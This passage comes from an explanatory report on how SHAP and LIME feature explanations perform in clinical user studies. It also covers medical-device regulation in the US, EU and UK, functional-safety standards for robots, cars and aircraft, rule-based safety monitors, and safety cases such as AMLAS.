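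The more the two sets of scores differed, the more often the clinicians chose the model that followed the rules. Each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34. The clinicians had several advantages over a doctor on a ward: a ten-minute training video and a short test on reading SHAP plots, knowledge of what to expect medically, and a second model for comparison. The models were about equally accurate on average, so choosing the one that followed the rules did not improve the predictions. The experiment supports showing SHAP plots to experts choosing a model, which is a different task from catching a model's errors on individual patients.

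Some explanations have small benefits and no obvious drawbacks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of responses in which people either followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers found no sign that people overrode wrong advice less often. In the *Nature Medicine* study, explanations did not make physicians more accurate than predictions alone, but physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

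Explanations may also work better when people can check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* studied explanations that directed readers to look for fluid around the lungs on the chest X-ray. Checking was easy because the X-ray was available throughout. However, each X-ray always came with the same advice, whether correct or incorrect, so differences between the images could explain some of the results. A SHAP score for blood pressure is harder to check. The doctor can confirm the reading, but can't tell from the patient whether the model gave it the right weight.

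Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions with clinicians who had them withheld. Withholding the predictions restored some of the accuracy lost to bad advice, but it also led to more false negatives, where clinicians miss something that needs treatment. This was true of clinicians who were new to AI, but not of those with experience of it. The method also depends on the system detecting its own unreliable predictions, which may not happen if the model is biased but confident.

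### Robots and vehicles

The clinicians in these experiments had time to think. The physicians in the simulated ward took more than five minutes per patient, and those in the ultrasound experiment took about 20 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 280 metres in 20 seconds. Even if the driver needs only two seconds to read an explanation, the car travels 28 metres in that time, and a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three.

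Faster software cannot solve this, because most of the delay is the time a person takes to look at the explanation, understand it and act. An explanation that arrives after the robot has moved is too late to prevent an accident, though it can help investigators. In an emergency, an operator needs a clear warning and a stop button, or a robot that stops by itself.

Some operators have time to consider an explanation, such as a supervisor who has a minute to approve a route or decide whether to restart a halted robot. The clinical evidence is more relevant to them, and it suggests caution. If a robot stops and the explanation gives a loose plastic sheet as the cause, the supervisor may be convinced and restart the robot even though a person is standing behind the sheet.

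Remote supervisors may also be less able than doctors to catch errors. The doctors who rejected extreme doses could check the patient's chart and monitor directly. A supervisor who sees only the robot's camera images can't see what the camera misses, and a SHAP or LIME explanation based on those images can't supply the missing information. A separate camera or a colleague on site could provide it.

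## What do regulators of medical devices ask for?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask manufacturers to show that a device is safe and works, and to give users enough information to interpret its output. SHAP or LIME can supply some of that information, but so can test results or a plain description of the inputs. None of the main laws or guidance documents on medical AI in these jurisdictions requires SHAP, LIME or any other named explanation method.

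Under American law, some software that advises doctors falls outside device regulation if the doctor can review the basis for its advice. An explanation can therefore help a product qualify for this exclusion.

The main texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 520(o) | Binding | Which software for doctors is exempt from device regulation |
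| US guidance on clinical decision support, January 2026 | Guidance | How software can let doctors review the basis for its advice |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft guidance | Evidence for approval, including tests of what users see |
| US, Canadian and British transparency principles, June 2024 | Voluntary | Information about a model's logic, when available |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Safety, performance and clinical evidence |
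| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding on medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Outputs that users can interpret, and human oversight |
| International principles on machine learning, January 2025 | Voluntary | Clear information for users, and monitoring |
| UK National Commission report, September 2026 | Recommendations | A future framework for AI in healthcare |

### When software is not a device

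The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a blood-pressure result or a clinical guideline.
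- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance includes many examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. These five show how the FDA applies the criteria:

| What the software does | Device? | Main reason |
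|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities in a scan and rates their severity | Yes | It analyses an image |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements | Yes | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without showing what influenced them | Yes | The doctor cannot review the basis |
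| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches clinical guidelines | No | The doctor can check the guidelines |

The fourth case is the only one in which an explanation could affect whether software counts as a device. X-ray classifiers are devices no matter how well their developers explain them. A system like Prescience is also a device, because it reads signals from monitors during surgery.

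The FDA does not accept urgent uses under the review test, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to check the basis for a recommendation. Before 2026, it placed this limit under the criterion about supporting decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and that it remains unclear which decisions count as urgent. In the guidance's examples, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant.

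### Could a list of scores pass the review test?

A list of SHAP or LIME scores would probably not be enough by itself. The FDA recommends telling the professional four things:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs

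SHAP and LIME scores fit under the last heading but cover only part of it. In the mammogram example, the developer had trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the software failed the test because it did not adequately disclose its inputs, gave too little detail about the data, and did not show "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A faithful SHAP list could fix the last problem. But a doctor could not learn from it whether the training data included enough women with dense breasts, and a list of the top five features would leave out the other inputs.

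SHAP can also hide a missing input. Suppose a patient has had no lactate test and the software fills in the average value. In a linear model, lactate's exact marginal score is then zero, because the score is proportional to the distance from the average. The doctor would see that lactate hardly mattered, but not that nobody measured it. The software has to report separately that the test is missing.

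In the FDA's examples, the products that pass rely on material a doctor can look up or compare, such as clinical guidelines, full study reports or data on similar patients. A doctor cannot check SHAP scores this way.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers may use other approaches if they meet the legal test. The FDA also considers it helpful for a professional to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient. SHAP or LIME scores might supply the rest of that explanation if the model has a few familiar inputs and its data are well described. An interpretable model would do this more directly, because the software could show the calculation itself.

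The legal test concerns what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA expects developers to run usability tests only in some cases. Software could therefore pass this test without evidence that doctors notice its errors. This is a weakness because explanations have rarely helped people reject wrong advice in experiments. Software that meets all four criteria also needs no FDA authorisation, so a misleading explanation could do more harm in such software than in an authorised device.

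### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Software that fails the review test can still reach the market as a device. The manufacturer usually has to show that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale or, for the riskiest products, provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Neither standard requires an explanation of each prediction. A manufacturer may submit SHAP scores, but they do not replace evidence of how well the device performs.

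The FDA's most detailed advice on AI-enabled medical devices is a 67-page draft guidance from January 2025. It covers the whole life of a product, including its data, risks and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025), and recommends what to include in a marketing submission (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

Under the FDA's draft, manufacturers can decide whether to display explanations. The agency acknowledges that explanation tools can increase transparency and users' confidence, but warns that badly designed or untested ones could mislead users, so it recommends validating them. A SHAP chart is therefore one more part of the user interface for the manufacturer to test. For Prescience, the test might check whether anaesthesiologists misread a high score for inhaled oxygen as advice to reduce the supply.

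This guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will be non-binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026. An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier.

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint transparency principles in June 2024. These treat explainability as one part of transparency and recommend sharing available information about a model's logic. So even if nobody can fully explain a model, the manufacturer can be open about it by reporting its training data, test results and known weaknesses.

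In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency asked how it should assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no duties, but the FDA plans to draft guidance on the subject.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. Software must perform reliably, and the manufacturer must verify and validate it. The regulation does not specifically require manufacturers to explain a model's individual predictions.

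The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A manufacturer does not automatically break this rule if its system lacks that ability.

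Interpreting an output can also require information that SHAP's feature scores do not give. If a sepsis model shows a score of 0.8, for example, the doctor needs to know whether 80% of patients with that score develop sepsis, within how many hours, and whether this held at hospitals like theirs.

Article 14 requires human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

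- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting outputs. These tools could include SHAP and LIME, but the manufacturer chooses which to use. The technical documentation must include an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. If a manufacturer relies on a SHAP chart, an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that users understand it and that it does not make them more confident in wrong predictions.

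### When the EU duties begin

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were late:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
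| Products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to update their plans, although many of the technical standards are still in development. These standards could eventually describe how to test explanations.

Many older devices will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. In 2031, a private clinic could therefore buy a new unit of an old model that has never had to meet Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A manufacturer that retrains a device's AI model will have to consider whether this counts as a significant change.

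The duties for medical devices may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit certain AI Act requirements, possibly including Articles 13 and 14, because product law already gives equal or better protection. Such limits may be easier to justify for risk management, which the device regulation covers in detail, than for the interpretation of AI outputs.

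The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change, amending both the device rules and the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), it would move medical devices from Section A of that list to Section B. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, each sector's own laws are supposed to include corresponding requirements later. In July 2026, EU lawmakers moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

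### Does the right to an explanation reach medical devices?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it does not apply to most medical devices. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Medical devices are usually classified as high-risk under Annex I.

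Emergency patient triage is an exception, because Annex III lists it. If a hospital used a triage device to decide who should wait, an affected patient might be able to ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital would then have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. SHAP scores could help it answer, but they would not show how much weight the nurse gave the prediction.

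Article 86 is also limited to cases where EU law does not already provide such a right, according to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to information about the logic behind some automated decisions. That right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it may not help a patient whose doctor considered the AI's advice and then decided independently.

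### International and British positions

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from several countries, including the United States. In January 2025, it published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The principles are voluntary and do not prescribe an explanation method.

One principle is to assess how the human and the AI perform together in the setting where they will work. For a device with SHAP explanations, this would mean comparing the decisions clinicians make with and without the explanations, including cases where the model is wrong. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues made this comparison for heat maps. Other principles call for giving users clear information and monitoring the device after it goes into use.

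In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor all kinds of medical devices after sale. More specific rules for AI may follow. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a future framework, with chapters on regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and transparency. According to its foreword, patients, carers and the wider public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight. The recommendations do not bind manufacturers unless the government or the MHRA acts on them.

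Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 shifting more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to monitoring in real-world use. A model may perform worse at a hospital with different patients or data systems, and nobody may notice for months.

SHAP could provide an early clue, because a manufacturer can calculate scores immediately but may wait months to learn which patients had cancer. If the average score for one measurement suddenly doubled, the manufacturer could investigate. But simple statistics on the inputs would also reveal many such changes, and steady scores would not prove that the predictions were still accurate.

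FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that let a manufacturer obtain advance approval for specified future changes. If a plan includes retraining and the device displays SHAP scores, the manufacturer could also plan to recheck them on the retrained model.

### How many authorised devices use these methods?

There is no official count of authorised devices that use SHAP or LIME. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices includes details such as the company, the date and the medical specialty, but not explanation methods. Anyone who wanted a figure would have to search the public summaries of individual devices.

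Such a search could easily give too low a count. A manufacturer might use SHAP to debug a model and not mention it in the summary, since the FDA does not require that disclosure. Counting every device that marks an image would give too high a count. If a model is designed to find suspicious areas in a scan, the marks are its predictions, not post-hoc explanations of them.

### Surgical robots

The United States and the EU regulate surgical robots as medical devices. In September 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on marketing submissions for these robots, which it calls robotically assisted surgical devices. Taylor reports that finalising the guidance quickly is another priority. FDA policy on AI updates can also apply to these robots. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) lists them among the products covered by an earlier version of the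 guidance on planned changes.

Adding explanations to a surgical robot's AI does not exempt it from FDA regulation if the AI analyses images or sensor signals. The same is true of some software used before an operation. One of the FDA's examples is software that builds a three-dimensional model of the airways from a CT scan to help surgeons place catheters. It is still a device, even though a surgeon has time to study the result.

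In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what the AI in a surgical robot does. Software that stops an instrument before it reaches an artery has a safety function, so it is a safety component. Software that only sorts recorded videos of operations would normally not be one, because its failure would not endanger the patient. The 2026 amendments clarify that AI does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

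Article 14 would require that the surgeon be able to intervene in or safely stop the software that protects the artery. SHAP scores could help only after the operation, for example by leading engineers to suspect that glare in the recorded camera image caused the software to miss the artery. The engineers could test this by adding and removing glare in the recording and rerunning the software.

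## What do the rules for robots, vehicles and aircraft ask for?

The rules for robots, vehicles and aircraft mainly require developers to identify what could hurt someone and to show that the safeguards rarely fail. SHAP and LIME scores cannot show how often safeguards fail, but they can help developers find errors in a model before anyone uses it. Aviation guidance gives explanations the largest role and distinguishes those for engineers from those for pilots. Many designs need fewer explanations because a simple monitor can override the learned controller.

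### How functional safety works

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system correctly performing a task, such as stopping a robot when someone comes too close. Engineers call such a task a safety function. The general standard is IEC 61508, and several industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for cars.

The developer compares the risk from each hazard with the highest risk that is tolerable. The safety function has to close the gap between the two. IEC 61508 expresses the required reduction as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in frequent or continuous use, each level sets a range for dangerous failures:

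| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Suppose a manufacturer decides that its robot may seriously injure someone at most once in 1,000 years of continuous operation, or 8.76 million hours. If every dangerous failure of the emergency braking would cause such an injury, the braking may have at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range.

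Proving this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 26 million hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 3,000 robots running for a year. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts and the share of failures that the system's self-checks detect.

These calculations cover random faults, such as a worn relay. IEC 61508 addresses systematic faults, such as a mistake in the code, by prescribing methods of design, review and testing that get stricter at higher levels. Higher levels also require the assessor to be more independent of the designers.

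### Why a feature score is not a failure rate

A SHAP score has the same units as the model's output. In the collision-risk example, the person contributed 0.5 to the robot's risk score and the heavy load 0.2. These numbers explain the model's output in one situation, but don't measure how often the model is wrong.

Two models with very different failure rates can have the same SHAP scores. Suppose two person detectors differ only in that one misses people who are kneeling. If none of the inputs that SHAP creates for a standing person resembles a kneeling person, both detectors get the same scores for the standing person. But if someone kneels in front of the robot once every 1,000 hours, the detector that misses kneeling people fails at nearly 9,000 times the rate allowed for the braking in the example.

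A safety check that uses the scores can have a measurable detection rate, however. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and software stops the robot whenever the scores look abnormal. If the software catches 60% of these errors, the rate of uncaught dangerous errors falls from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers would measure the 60% by planting errors and counting how many the software catches, so the figure would be just as valid if the scores were unfaithful to the model.

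The scores fit better among the methods for avoiding systematic faults, since most of a trained model's mistakes are systematic. But IEC 61508 gives little guidance on trained models. Its 2010 edition assumes that people write the software and advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO and IEC addressed part of this gap in January 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It puts AI technology into three classes:

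- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra measures that make up for the shortfall.
- Class III: nobody has identified measures that would be enough.

A small decision tree might be in Class I, because an engineer can review it like ordinary code. A deep network that recognises people would be in Class II at best. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that cannot affect a safety function, and it discusses explainability as one of several properties that influence risk. The report contains only advice, but its successor, TS 22440, can set requirements because it is a technical specification. It was still a draft in 2025.

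### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It covers industrial robots and most other machines with moving parts.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the regulation lists six categories that always need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two of these cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One is for separate safety components, and the other is for systems built into a machine, where the notified body assesses only the learned system.

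A conventional scanner that detects people is on a different list. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers can assess products on that list without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The EU recognises harmonised standards as a way of meeting its law.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only models that keep learning in use, or also the far more common models that stop learning before sale. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation, but the guide's advice on AI was still pending in April 2026.

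Whether a learned person detector's model counts as self-evolving may make little difference at first. If it doesn't, the detector belongs on the same list as the conventional scanner. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards for AI are available under the regulation yet, so the manufacturer would probably still need a notified body.

The regulation also has design rules for self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. These machines must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for one year, solely so that a national authority can check compliance.

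This duty does not require SHAP or LIME scores. Recording the inputs, the outputs and the model version is more useful, because engineers can later calculate scores from them with any background data, but cannot recover the inputs from the scores. A robot that makes ten decisions per second, each from 50 four-byte sensor readings, would produce about 63 gigabytes of inputs in a year. Camera images would need far more storage.

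The regulation comes closest to requiring an explanation in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell operators about its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why". A short message such as "Slowing down: person on the left" would suit an operator better than a bar chart of SHAP scores. The message must also be true, which the developer can test by removing the person and checking whether the robot still slows down.

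When EU lawmakers limited the direct effect of the AI Act on machinery in July 2026, they told the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include outputs that users can interpret. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires them to apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation may apply without them for up to 18 months.

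The main technical standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the workplace around it. The new edition gives more explicit reliability requirements for safety functions, such as limiting the robot's speed or stopping it, but it does not require feature scores.

### Road vehicles

A car can be dangerous even if nothing in it has failed. For example, its camera may work properly while its software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, so ISO published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation.

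ISO 21448 comes closer than the other standards to recommending explanations. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether a learned model bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, such as a watermark in the training images. They add that developers can use this analysis as a pass-or-fail criterion when validating the model.

The developer still has to define what counts as a pass. For a pedestrian detector, the rule could be that at least 80% of a heat map's total score must fall on the pedestrian. A useless network might meet this rule, because Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps trace the objects in a picture whatever the network has learned. The rule might also exclude a good network if the map also highlights a watermark that training gave the network no reason to use, as in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

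Changing the image gives a clearer criterion. If the developer suspects that the detector relies on zebra crossings, the rule could be that it must still find every pedestrian in 1,000 scenes after an editor removes the crossing. SHAP or LIME might have raised the suspicion, but the result does not depend on their scores. If the detector passes, the true miss rate for such scenes is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rules out heavy reliance on crossings but falls far short of showing that the car is safe.

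ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both car standards to AI. It covers the whole life of a model, from its safety requirements and training data to monitoring on the road. Developers can use explanations to analyse errors, but they do not have to use SHAP or LIME. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO must replace or withdraw after six years at most.

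### Aircraft and drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began working on neural networks with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) was an early joint report. The work took place in 2020 and 2021, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its example was a neural network for detecting other aircraft in camera images.

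Developers of conventional aircraft systems follow a V-shaped process, down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. EASA and Daedalean turned this into a W-shaped process for neural networks. Developers first prepare the data, train the network and test it on data they held back. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. For the same reason, SHAP scores computed on the development computer may not be valid for the converted network.

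The project surveyed explanation methods and asked which gaps in this process they could fill, "if any". It concluded that the methods could contribute to assurance during development and to human-machine interaction. It also looked at checks that don't provide explanations, such as detecting images unlike the training data. Cima and colleagues considered this detection essential because test results are weak evidence of how a network will perform on unfamiliar kinds of input.

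EASA developed the distinction between the two uses in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper sets out separate objectives for each:

| | Development and investigation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the explanation | Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators | Pilots and other users, such as air traffic controllers |
| When | Before approval and after a flight | During the task |
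| What the developer must provide | A list of who needs which explanations, suitable methods for producing them, and recorded data from operation | Valid explanations that are clear, relevant and timely, with more detail on request and an indication of how reliable the output is |

SHAP and LIME suit the first column much better. If the network misses an aircraft, LIME scores for the recorded images may lead an investigator to suspect a smear on the lens. The investigator can then test that suspicion by editing the images.

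A pilot has little time to read a heat map and needs something simpler, such as the other aircraft's direction and distance and how certain the system is. Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 60 metres per second each close a three-kilometre gap in 25 seconds. A common American estimate is that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way.

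On a drone, the remote pilot takes the place of the crew. The controller studied by He and colleagues would generate 30 sets of SHAP scores per second. No pilot could follow that many, but an engineer could study the scores from the few seconds before a crash.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These form a general framework, which a second proposal planned for 2026 would connect to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the framework includes explainability, classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and takes their effect on safety into account.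 A system that only advises the pilot would therefore face different requirements from one that steers the aircraft.

The AI Act leaves aviation more freedom than it leaves machinery. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but the Council of the EU's text sets no deadline like the one for machinery.

### Limiting a learned controller with a simple monitor

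For some hazards, developers can add a safety monitor instead of relying on explanations. The monitor is a separate, much simpler program that checks each action the learned controller proposes against a fixed rule. If the action breaks the rule, the monitor blocks it and puts the machine into a safe state. Engineers can verify the monitor with conventional methods because people wrote its rule and can read it.

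For a warehouse robot, the rule might be that it must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. The distance it needs is

d = u(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the robot's speed, u is the person's walking speed, t is the reaction time of the monitor and brakes, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. The next two are how far the robot travels before and during braking.

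Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the robot slows by 3 metres per second every second, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The robot then needs 2.3 metres of separation at 1.5 metres per second, and 1.1 metres at 0.5 metres per second. If a scanner detects someone two metres away, the monitor allows the lower speed but blocks the higher one, regardless of how the controller chose it.

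This also makes the learned part easier to test. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous movement once every 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of these. People are then in danger once every 10 million hours, which is within the limit for the robot in the earlier example. Estimating the controller's rate takes a few thousand hours of testing, compared with 26 million for the whole system.

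The calculation is valid only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. If both use the same camera, dust on its lens could cause the controller to drive towards a person and prevent the monitor from detecting the error. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor.

This design also fits the Machinery Regulation, because a monitor can keep the robot within its defined movement space. If the monitor performs the safety function, the learned controller may not need the outside assessment required for learned safety functions. The manufacturer would have to show that the monitor contains the controller's errors, since the 2026 amendments to the AI Act treat any AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

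SHAP and LIME can still help developers improve the controller. If the monitor keeps stopping the robot in one aisle, a developer may infer from the scores that the controller is reacting to reflections on the floor. A wrong explanation would waste the developer's time but not expose anyone to a collision.

A monitor protects only against the hazards its rule covers. One that checks distance will not prevent the robot from dropping its load. Stopping is not always safe either. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its monitor has to hand over to a conventional backup controller while there is still time to recover.

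The monitor may also need machine learning. A laser scanner can detect that something is in the way, but a robot that is allowed to touch pallets and must never touch people has to tell the two apart. If only a trained network can do that reliably, the network performs the safety function, and the manufacturer has to justify relying on it.

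## What can SHAP and LIME contribute to a safety case?

SHAP and LIME scores can support some of the smaller claims in a safety case, such as that developers checked whether the model relied on irrelevant inputs and dealt with any cases they found. The scores cannot establish the main claim, that the system is safe enough for its intended use, because they do not measure how often it fails. The smaller claims usually also need direct tests of the model.

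### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so engineers often draw the case as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation.

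When a safety case uses a SHAP plot as evidence, the weak part is usually the argument connecting the plot to a claim about the model. The plot may accurately record a calculation, but someone still has to justify the step from "the load had a SHAP value of 0.2" to "the model uses the load sensibly".

Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including empirical, mechanistic and expert-driven evidence. KernelSHAP and LIME only run the model on altered inputs and summarise the outputs, so their scores are closer to empirical evidence than to mechanistic evidence, which comes from inspecting the model's inner workings. If a doctor then judges whether the scores make medical sense, that adds expert-driven evidence, but the doctor can favour a plausible explanation over one that is faithful to the model.

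AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

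1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model with new data and, where possible, mathematical proof.
6. Install the model in the system, test it again and monitor it in use.

Their example is a car that has to recognise stop signs. One requirement is that the model detects a sign in the correct place in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it. The developers turn this into a minimum score on a standard measure of detection accuracy, which the model must also reach in rain, fog and glare. For verification, a separate team adds difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

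AMLAS supplies a reusable outline of the argument for each stage. None of these outlines lists SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method as evidence, but developers could still record surprising scores in the training log, along with what they did about them, and use those scores to choose difficult images for verification. The scores would be a small part of the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

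Ward and Habli (2020), also at York, wrote a separate outline for explanations in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. The developer has to show that the explanation uses the right method, reaches the right people at the right time and place, and has a format they can understand. The method must provide the kind of explanation the claim needs and be faithful enough to the model. Drone crash investigators have time to study a SHAP chart, so it could easily meet the requirements for timing and format, but its faithfulness would be much harder to show.

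### The ventilator case

Jia and colleagues worked through a safety argument for the neural network in their ventilator project. The network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may urgently need to put it back. If they wait too long, the patient suffers unnecessary discomfort and is more likely to develop complications such as pneumonia.

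The researchers used 25 features from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The scores, 0.923 for the network and 0.827 for logistic regression, are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who is ready above a random patient who is not. The network therefore ranked about 8% of such pairs wrongly, and logistic regression about 17%. The researchers chose the network because of this difference, even though nobody can read it directly.

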